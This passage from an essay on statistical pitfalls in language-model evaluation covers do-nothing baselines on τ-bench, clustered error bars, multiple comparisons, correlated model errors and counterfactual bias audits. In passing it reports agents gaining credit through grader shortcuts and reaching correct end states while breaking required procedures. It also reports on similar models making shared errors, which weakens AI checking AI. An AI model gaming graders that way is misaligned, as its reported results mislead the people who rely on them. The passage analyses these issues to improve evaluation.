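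Even in the first row, the 11% describes only the other 62 tasks. An evaluator might want to use it as an estimate of θ, the share of all the tasks that the agent can do properly. That requires a model in which the agent passes the tasks it can do and also gets the remaining inaction tasks for free:

$$S = f + (1-f)\,\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{S-f}{1-f} = \frac{0.07}{0.62} \approx 0.11$$

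Test-makers have long used this formula to correct for guessing. It is valid here only if the agent's ability to do a task is unrelated to whether inaction would pass it. That seems doubtful for τ-bench, because recognising a forbidden request mostly requires reading the policy, while rebooking a passenger requires a series of correct database changes. An agent could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

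An evaluator who has the result for each task doesn't need either assumption. She can report the two pass rates separately, in which case the do-nothing agent scores 100% on one and 0% on the other.

Shao and colleagues also avoid subtracting an overall floor. They define inflation as the difference between a run's score through a shortcut and a score on the same task without the shortcut, obtained for instance by repairing the grader or rerunning the agent. For the empty WildClawBench submission, the inflation was 1.00, the full score. A similar procedure for τ-bench would regrade the agent's refusals with a stricter check and remove only the passes that fail it. The 45% might not change, since the agent may have earned all of those passes.

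### When refusing is the skill

τ-bench includes the impossible requests on purpose, and there is a good case for keeping them. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs to know that the agent will sometimes refuse. If the benchmark contained only requests that the policy allows, an agent that agreed to everything could score very well. On this view, a pass on the refund task is a real success, because the agent could have paid a customer who was asking for the money and didn't.

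This seems right about the tasks, but it doesn't justify the grading. The unchanged database shows that the agent did no harm, but not that it read the fare rule or told the customer anything. The 38% floor comes from treating these as the same. Zhu and colleagues are not quite consistent about where the fault lies. Their introduction uses τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, while their item-by-item assessment faults the grading. The second description fits better. The scoring program does react to mistakes when there is something to compare. When Zhang and colleagues altered one database change in a passing run, its score fell from 1 to 0.

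The simplest repair is to require a reply that states the refusal and the reason for it. Searching for the word "non-refundable" would be too weak, because the word could also appear in a database dump or in a reply saying that the ticket is *not* non-refundable. The checklist has items for both loopholes. A person or a language model would have to read the reply, and a language model's judgements need checking too, as WebArena's "N/A" tasks show.

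A benchmark can also use the record of what the agent did. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audit passing results using saved records of each step. For each value in a correct answer, they look for its origin in the output of a command the agent ran, in the material it was given, or in text it typed itself. A value with no visible origin is a reason for closer review but does not by itself prove cheating. They tested this on other benchmarks, but the idea carries over to refusals. The record should show that the agent opened the booking and saw the fare type before it refused.

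Such checks may also matter for agents that do act. Sediqin and colleagues cite Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, agents reached the correct final state but violated the required procedure. Sediqin and colleagues also audited 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and only 19 cleared all their checks. That figure shouldn't be read as the share of honest passes, because a pass also failed if the agent's score changed too much when it repeated the task, or if the grader couldn't be rerun.

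Even if the benchmark required a reply and a lookup, a slightly better trivial agent could still earn points by opening every booking, quoting the fare type and refusing. To prevent this, the benchmark could pair each forbidden refund with a nearly identical request that the policy allows, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. Agents that always refuse or always agree would then score zero. An agent that decided by coin toss but carried out each decision perfectly would still get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

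## Error bars that treat questions and models as independent

The 25% of a random guesser and the 38% of an agent that does nothing are both averages. To get a p-value, an evaluator also has to know how widely scores vary around the average, and the usual calculation assumes that the results on different questions are independent. When questions are related, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, which makes extreme scores more common. The evaluator will then report nonexistent abilities too often, even with exactly the right baseline.

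Suppose the 100 four-option questions from the earlier example are about 20 passages, with five questions on each. A model that can't follow the passages might still make a guess about each one. If that guess determined all five answers, the test would contain only 20 independent guesses. Questions written from a template, with only the names and numbers changed, cause the same problem.

### The design effect

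Let σ² be the variance of the score on one question, m the number of questions per passage, and ρ the correlation between the scores on two questions about the same passage. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance, here ρσ², for every ordered pair. A passage has m(m−1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its number of correct answers is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

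If the passages are independent of each other, the variances of all n/m passages add up. Dividing by n² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the average score:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

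Suppose a guesser follows its hunch about the passage on half the questions, at random, and guesses afresh on the rest. The results of two questions on the same passage are linked only when both follow the hunch, which happens a quarter of the time, so ρ = 0.25. With m = 5, the design effect is 2, and the 100 questions give as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard deviation of the number correct rises from 4.3 to 6.1, and the p-value for 34 correct rises from 0.0276 to about 0.08 (using the normal approximation).

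An evaluator who ignores the passages and declares an effect at 33 or more correct answers, the threshold for p ≤ 0.05, has a false positive rate of about 11%. That is about the same as for the independent guesser with a true rate of 27%. With 10,000 questions, though, the 27% guesser passes almost every time, while the guesser with hunches passes only about 12% of the time, because the real spread and the assumed spread shrink in proportion. The error from ignoring passages gets worse with more questions per passage, but not with more passages.

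The ρ in this calculation has to describe a model without the ability. A model that picks letters at random has ρ = 0 however closely the questions are related, provided the right answers are in random positions. An able model's scores usually correlate within passages because some passages are harder than others, so an evaluator can't estimate a guesser's ρ from an able model's results.

### Clustered standard errors

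An evaluator who wants to know how precisely a test has measured an able model does need the correlation in that model's own scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced a method for this that many language-model evaluators now cite, the clustered standard error, which he took from the social sciences. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Miller's version adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster c, such as a passage:

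$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}}$$

Here d_ic is the score on question i of cluster c minus the model's average score. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. The formula does not require equal cluster sizes or a single value of ρ.

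Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | True coverage of an ordinary "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 48% |
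| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 92% |

The MGSM figures imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and ignoring those clusters has little effect on the error bars. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading comprehension.

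Warnings about violated independence are older than language-model benchmarks. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers from four decades, cites examples from 1998 and 2000. Since Miller's paper, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) has provided software that resamples whole clusters and can also treat repeated answers to the same question as a cluster.

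*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations with 250 clusters in which clustered standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones. It also extends Miller's approach to several language models by using a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much scores vary between clusters and between questions. In an early version of the simulation, a mixed-effects model estimated zero variation between clusters, although the data had been simulated with some. An estimate of no clustering is therefore weak evidence that the questions are independent.

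Both kinds of error bar are unreliable on small tests. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get some of the next 30 wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow below a few hundred data points. Clustering makes this problem harder to avoid, since a 100-question test with 20 passages gives Miller's formula only 20 independent units.

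### The questions on the test and others like them

Miller treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. Someone who only wants to know how a model does on these particular questions doesn't need to account for error from sampling questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions of the same kind that could have been on the test.

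They need different intervals because a score varies for two reasons. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and another set of questions might suit it better or worse. Only the first affects benchmark accuracy. Write x for the model's chance of getting a question right, and suppose the model answers each of n questions K times. Then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{nK}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

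More attempts at each question shrink the first variance towards zero, but only more questions can reduce the contribution of Var(x) to the second. For a blind guesser, x is 0.25 on every question, so Var(x) is zero and the two variances are equal.

Suppose two models each answer the same 200 questions eight times. Each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, as in an example of Miller's. The two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, and one model scores four percentage points higher.

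| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the lead | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% interval | 1.2 to 6.8 | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The evaluator can say that the first model is better on these 200 questions, but not yet that it would be better on another 200 from the same source.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On the same data, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n) gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, because it includes the variation between questions, which is irrelevant when the questions are fixed.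 With one attempt per question and the evenly spread chances above, the interval would be about 22% too wide. An error bar that is valid for generalized accuracy can therefore hide a real difference in benchmark accuracy.

The NIST publication favours generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. These mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but need more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. They can also show where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about formal logic. On the table task, their results varied less when they repeated the same question but more from one question to the next, so new questions would improve that task's estimate more than repeated attempts at the old ones.

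### Six comparisons among four models

When two models answer the same questions, their scores are not independent either, because both tend to do worse on the harder questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, which gives

$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. With r = 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance. An evaluator who treats the models as independent leaves out the last term and gets an interval that is too wide.

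Comparing more models takes more tests, and four models make six pairs. If all four are equally good and the evaluator tests each pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found a rate of 19.2%. The rate is lower because the tests overlap, so one model's lucky score affects all three of its comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4.2%. A single test of whether *any* of the models differ found a false difference 5.2% of the time.

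He then compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. When he used an equally defensible mixed-effects model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

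Larger tests don't remove the problem. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, corrected for all 36 comparisons, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, which had a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers question by question. He points out that pairing could only reduce the number of doubtful gaps, but this assumes that the questions are independent, which can't be checked from overall scores. As with the best of several prompts, the correction has to include comparisons that the evaluator made but didn't report.

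### When two models get the same question wrong

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work, but a checker that makes the same mistakes will miss many of them. Researchers have therefore measured how often models err together. The simplest null hypothesis is that models err independently, so two models that each get 30% of the questions wrong should both be wrong on 9% (30% × 30%).

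Suppose, though, that each model errs on 10% of the questions in an easy half of the test and 50% of those in a hard half. Its overall error rate is still 30%. If the models err independently within each half, both are wrong on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2) = 0.13$$

of the questions. The extra four points are the variance of the error rate across questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the models would share about 130 errors where the simple null predicts 90, a difference of more than four standard deviations. The evaluator could correctly reject that null and wrongly announce a shared flaw, when the models share nothing except the test.

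Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a null of this simple kind for their similarity measure, CAPA. Their imaginary independent model gives the right option the same probability on every question, equal to the real model's average, and divides the rest evenly among the wrong options. For k options, two such models with averages p₁ and p₂ agree with probability

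$$p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond the level expected by chance given their accuracies, as a fraction of the maximum possible excess. Across 130 models, it rose with accuracy. To check whether question difficulty might explain the rise, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models got them right. They found nearly the same average CAPA at each level and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. But these averages combine strong and weak models, so they don't show whether CAPA still rises with accuracy among equally difficult questions.

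*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at questions that both models got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong option. This restriction avoids the 9%-or-13% problem. Under the paper's null hypothesis, each model is equally likely to choose any wrong option, which predicts agreement of 33% on the HELM leaderboard and 12.7% on Hugging Face's. The observed averages were 60% and 42.3%.

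Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, however. If one of the three attracts 75% of the errors, another 15% and the last 10%, two unrelated models will choose the same one about 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is the HELM figure. Models may favor one option because they absorbed the same misconception from similar training data, which would be a shared flaw. They may also favor it because the test-writer made it deliberately tempting, or because it is the correct answer and the answer key is wrong.

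Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built the pull of wrong answers into their null. They had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate h, the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Among attempts where at least one of the two models is wrong, their null predicts the same wrong answer with probability

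$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\,h$$

where p_i and p_j are now the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. Since it multiplies overall error rates, difficulty can still create an excess. In the easy-and-hard example the fraction is 18%, but the true figure is 28%. With h = 0.5, two unrelated models would score about 0.05 on Tieman and Markou's scale, where zero means independence. The pairs whose writing was least alike, by a measure based on text compression, averaged 0.086, so difficulty could account for much of that. It is a less likely explanation for the higher average of 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

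Numerical answers need a different baseline, because forecasters who never consult each other can still make correlated errors. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance, for example, have perfectly correlated errors, since the outcomes alone determine whether each forecast was too high or too low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, "far higher than would be expected from independent forecasters". The paper also cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is a better comparison than zero, although the figure for humans would depend on how predictable these events were.

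*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result. The errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.827, which fell to 0.64–0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain the correlation. The paper states that the correlations do not identify the cause.

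Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues with a null that includes difficulty. Their null comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives model j an ability θ_j and item i two parameters, one for how easy it is (d_i) and one for how strongly ability matters (a_i):

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

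Here Φ uses the normal curve to convert any number into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the null also allows for tempting wrong options. After fitting this null, Jo and colleagues checked whether the remaining errors were correlated. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not show that the models are independent, because the difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers. If the hard half of the test in the earlier example is hard because both models learned from the same faulty sources, the null will count the fault as difficulty and predict 13% shared errors, so the test will detect no excess. Jo and colleagues showed this with programs that predict people's incomes. When they fitted the null only to random forests, one family of such programs, the forests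 appeared unrelated. When they added other kinds of program, which had difficulty with different cases, the forests' excess agreement appeared. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM when other companies' models were added to the analysis. Difficulty ratings from the people who wrote the questions may not solve this, since NIST found only a weak relationship on GPQA-Diamond between such ratings and how difficult the questions were for the models.

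A more flexible null makes the problem worse. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement the null may account for. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models lacked shared flaws or were too similar for the method to detect any. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and when the null allowed two kinds of ability, these models fell into two groups. The groups matched developers and model families more closely than they matched any difference between subjects, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some real dependence.

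Comparing pairs of models with other pairs on the same questions avoids some of these difficulties, since the tempting options are the same for every pair. Kim and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, after adjusting for accuracy. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of 60% across all pairs. Tempting options are a very poor explanation for such high agreement, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

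## Tests for demographic bias that edit one detail of a prompt

To test whether a model treats men and women differently, an evaluator can take a medical question about a 52-year-old man, change only "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she", and give the model both versions. She does this with several hundred questions and counts how often the answer changes. Researchers call this method counterfactual prompting and the share of changed answers the flip rate.

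Tests that change a patient's gender in a prompt need a baseline, because the edit also changes the wording, and a model that ignored gender completely might still react to that. Without a baseline, the implicit null hypothesis is a flip rate of zero, because an unbiased model should answer both versions alike if gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. Every changed answer then counts as evidence of bias.

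Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trace the problem to the assumption that it makes no difference which version of a treatment people get. Researchers in causal inference call this treatment variation irrelevance. A trial of "exercise" violates this assumption if running and swimming have different effects, because the result then depends on which one the patients did. A change of gender in a prompt also comes in many versions. The evaluator can change the pronouns, a line reading "Gender: F" or the patient's name, and each edit gives the model different words. The flip rate for any one version mixes the effect of gender with the effect of those particular words.

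### A paraphrase as the baseline

Yang and colleagues replace the baseline of zero with how often a model's answer changes after a rewording that should not change the right answer. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and left out those where gender matters clinically. For each question, they made one version with the patient's gender swapped and another in which GPT-5.2 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence. Two DeepSeek models answered all the versions.

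| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | One-sided p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The paper's abstract gives only the small model's result, as an example of a gender effect that may be only sensitivity to wording. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but gender swaps changed significantly more of them than paraphrases did. This doesn't show that the two models differ, because both results fit an excess of one or two percentage points for gender swaps over paraphrases. The measured excess was 0.8 points for the small model and 1.4 for the large one, with standard errors, calculated from the p-values, of about 1.3 and 0.8 points.

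The comparison is fair only if the gender swap and the paraphrase change about the same amount of text. When Yang and colleagues gave a small Llama model increasingly heavy paraphrases of patient cases, its flip rate on one question rose from 6% with 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) changed to 14% with 60% changed. So they measured the share of tokens that each gender swap changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. It had up to 50 attempts, and if none came close enough, they normally kept the nearest one below the target. In one case where the swap changed a single token, the paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

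Each case then has two measurements, one for the swap and one for the paraphrase, and the test uses the difference between them, as in Miller's paired comparison of two models. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole cases, keeping each case's two measurements together.

They also measured changes in the model's answer probabilities, which are more informative than changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the drop usually doesn't count as a flip. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, is about 0.02 here. A paired t-test can then check whether such divergences are larger on average after the swap than after the paraphrase. In simulations with effects of known size, this test detected moderate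 effects reliably, while flip rates detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected from false positives. However, some developers, including Anthropic for Claude, don't make these probabilities available.

### Two published findings, tested again

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, rewrote 100 patient cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, or making the patient's language more "colorful". Four language models and 36 medical students judged whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource. The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style.

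Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this study on two Llama models, with matched paraphrases as the baseline. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, and only five were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five concerned the colorful rewrites on the smaller model, and none of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant. If every null had been true, the corrected threshold would have produced about 0.5 false positives on average. The effect of the colorful rewrites is therefore probably real, although the five tests overlap a good deal.

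More of the original finding held up when Yang and colleagues used a weaker baseline, the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded this baseline, including gender swaps on two of the three questions for the larger model. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. However, the two comparisons used different statistics, and Yang and colleagues did not try to work out how much of the difference this explains.

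The reanalysis does not settle the comparison with clinicians. The medical students never saw the paraphrases, so any rewording, gender edits included, may still change a model's answers more easily than a doctor's. The original measure is also open to doubt. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which describes how well a rater's answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. A rater who nearly always says yes gets a low score even if no edit changes an answer, because there is almost nothing to predict. A model that says yes to 99% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.08 bits. A clinician who says yes to half of them and changes one answer in five scores 0.28 bits and so appears more stable. The models in the study recommended resources almost every time and home care almost never, so the measure may account for some of the clinicians' advantage.

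Members of the MedPerturb team have since repeated the claim using a larger benchmark, without citing Yang and colleagues. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with ten physicians. Because a rewrite might change the medical facts, it also reports results for just the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2.

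Part of that contrast comes from how the cases were selected. The researchers kept the cases on which physicians had been stable and then measured physicians' stability on those same cases, but no similar filter favoured the models. The comparison also can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether a patient needs a visit fell from 82.8% to 59.6% after gender swaps and to 59.5% after gender removal, which could also happen if any rewrite lowered its accuracy.

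In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) wrote 50 cases in which a patient ought to receive pain medication and varied the patient's race, gender and name. OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned an average probability of 26.6% to refusing medication to Black women and 24.8% to refusing it to white men. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 13 were significant after correction. The pattern was different for the older GPT-2, which mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

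When Yang and colleagues reran the GPT-2 experiment, five of the 28 comparisons were significant. In four of them, a paraphrase of matching length also shifted the refusal probability significantly. This is weaker evidence than the MedPerturb reanalysis, because two significant effects can differ in size. In a separate analysis, they tested for a shift against Black or Asian patients in three models, with two baselines each. The only significant result of the 12 was for Asian men in GPT-2, with a fixed added sentence as the baseline. It was not significant with the paraphrase baseline. They also note that Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, found no significant overall bias when they gave the Q-Pain cases to eight newer models.

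Logé and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They suggested that future work use a baseline that leaves out race and gender, or one with an irrelevant description of the patient, such as "green" or "short".

### Equal rates of change can hide a bias

A flip rate measures how often answers change, but not in which direction. Yang and colleagues showed this with short professional biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which profession each person had, then swapped the person's gender and asked again. Swapping the gender changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, a difference an evaluator could easily dismiss.

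Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%, and swapping to male raised the log-odds by the same amount. The p-value was far below 10⁻²⁰. Few answers changed because the models were extremely confident about most biographies, and the shift was large enough to change only borderline ones. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the directional shift was as clear as before.

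A little algebra shows why flip rates are so insensitive to bias. Suppose a model says yes with probability p to the version about a man and q to the version about a woman, and that the two answers are independent. The probability that they differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is how often two runs of the same version would differ, averaged over the two versions. Bias adds only the square of the gap between p and q to the flip rate. *Instability Floors* (2026), a method for auditing clinical agents, uses this relation and recommends a separate test for the direction of the flips. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.85, the flip rate is 18.5%, one percentage point above the 17.5% expected from reruns. Yet 14.25% of the pairs favour the man and 4.25% favour the woman, a ratio of more than three to one.

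A hypothetical example shows what a test for direction can add. (Yang and colleagues do not report directions for MedQA, whose questions have four options.) Suppose a model must say whether to order a scan in each of 919 cases, all describing men. Swapping the gender changes 137 answers (14.9%), and a paraphrase of the same length also changes 137.

| Hypothetical edit | Yes became no | No became yes | Total changed | Two-sided sign test |
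|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 90 | 47 | 137 | p ≈ 0.0003 |
| Paraphrase | 69 | 68 | 137 | p = 1 |

The sign test uses only the changed answers. Its null hypothesis is that each change is equally likely to go either way, so the number of changes from yes to no behaves like heads in 137 tosses of a fair coin:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=90}^{137}\binom{137}{k}\,0.5^{137} \approx 0.0003$$

The flip rates are identical, so comparing them cannot show a difference. But the model orders 43 fewer scans for women than for men with the same symptoms, or 4.7 fewer per hundred patients.

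The fair-coin null may also be wrong. In the Q-Pain replication, paraphrases alone shifted the average probability of refusal, so an edit with no demographic content can push answers in one direction. The 69-to-68 split suggests that this didn't happen in the hypothetical case, although 137 changes are too few to be sure. If the evaluator compares 90 out of 137 with the observed 69 out of 137 instead of an exact half, and treats the two sets of changes as independent, the p-value rises to about 0.01. She could also start with equal numbers of men and women. A general effect of editing would then count against women in half the cases and against men in the rest, and would largely cancel out.

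This also affects how to read Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. They used 70 of its scenarios and tested 14 changes to a person's gender, race or age. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in Llama 3.1 70B, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 changes differed significantly from a paraphrase, but these tests measured only the size of the change, not its direction. Yang and colleagues do not report the average shift after a paraphrase, which might be close to zero. They recorded the log-odds for all three versions of each scenario, so a paired test of the signed shifts seems feasible.

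### What the paraphrase baseline can miss

A paraphrase may change a prompt's meaning. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a patient whose arms ache after sneezing asks, "Should I be worried?!" The heavy paraphrase they matched to a colorful rewrite ends with "should I be worried or consider this urgent?" That addition could matter in a test of whether patients need urgent care. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes raise the baseline and make real effects harder to detect. The problem is probably smaller for gender swaps, where the matching paraphrase often changes only a word or two. But edits that change the same number of words can differ in importance, and replacing "somewhat" with a synonym may be a much milder edit than changing the patient's gender.

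An unstable model also passes this kind of test more easily. Its answers change so often after a paraphrase that a moderate gender effect is hard to see, though the same effect would be clear in a steadier model. If changing a patient's gender changes her treatment, it hardly helps her that a synonym might have done the same, and a hospital might reject the model as unreliable. But this unreliability doesn't show that the model treats women worse than men, which is usually what a bias audit sets out to establish, and it requires a different fix.

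Small samples add to the difficulty, since each MedPerturb test used only 100 cases. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each changed about 10% of the answers independently, the swap would have to change about 11 more answers than the paraphrase to reach the corrected threshold. The test would usually miss differences of a few points, like those on MedQA. Yang and colleagues checked that their method could find a very large effect by swapping the gender and asking whether the patient was male, but this is little evidence that it could find small ones. They therefore describe their null results only as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline.

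Other recent audits vary widely in their choice of baseline. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added demographic prefixes to 150 MedQA questions and found that 20.3% of 5,400 answers differed from those given without a prefix. That figure includes any changes that a prefix with no demographic content would also have caused. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a test close to what Logé and colleagues had proposed, in which the word "standing" replaced "White" or "Black" in prompts to five models. This placebo word lowered the models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.008, whereas "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102. The demographic effects remain after subtracting the effect of the placebo. Several placebo words would make a better baseline, though, because a single one can't show how much the effects of such words vary.

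The opposite mistake is to treat a low flip rate as proof of fairness. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), demographic edits changed 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models. Because the rates in all ten decision areas were below a 5% noise baseline, the paper infers that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. A single baseline is unlikely to suit all ten areas. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements from *Instability Floors* in which one clinical agent changed its action between identical runs in 2.2% of cases for intensive-care decisions and 17.9% for caution with controlled substances. Even with the right baseline, the comparison could miss a small bias in one direction, because such a bias would hardly raise the flip rate.

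The pain-management audit takes more precautions. It uses two names for each demographic group, so that evaluators don't mistake a reaction to one name for a reaction to the group, and it runs both versions of a case with the same random seed. It reports each estimate with the variation between reruns and the smallest effect the audit could have detected. It also uses equivalence margins, limits within which a difference counts as too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval lies inside those limits, the evaluator has evidence that any bias is small. If the interval extends beyond them, a non-significant result doesn't show whether any bias is small.

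## Tests of whether a model notices a concept inserted into its activations

An evaluator can also edit the model's internal state without changing the prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Researchers can compute a similar list, called a vector, that represents a concept such as bread. They add this vector to the activations at one layer, ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and count how often it answers yes. A model that noticed such insertions would have some access to its own internal states, an ability researchers call introspection. Introspection matters to developers because a model's reports about its own reasoning are more informative if they depend on that reasoning.

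### Trials without a vector

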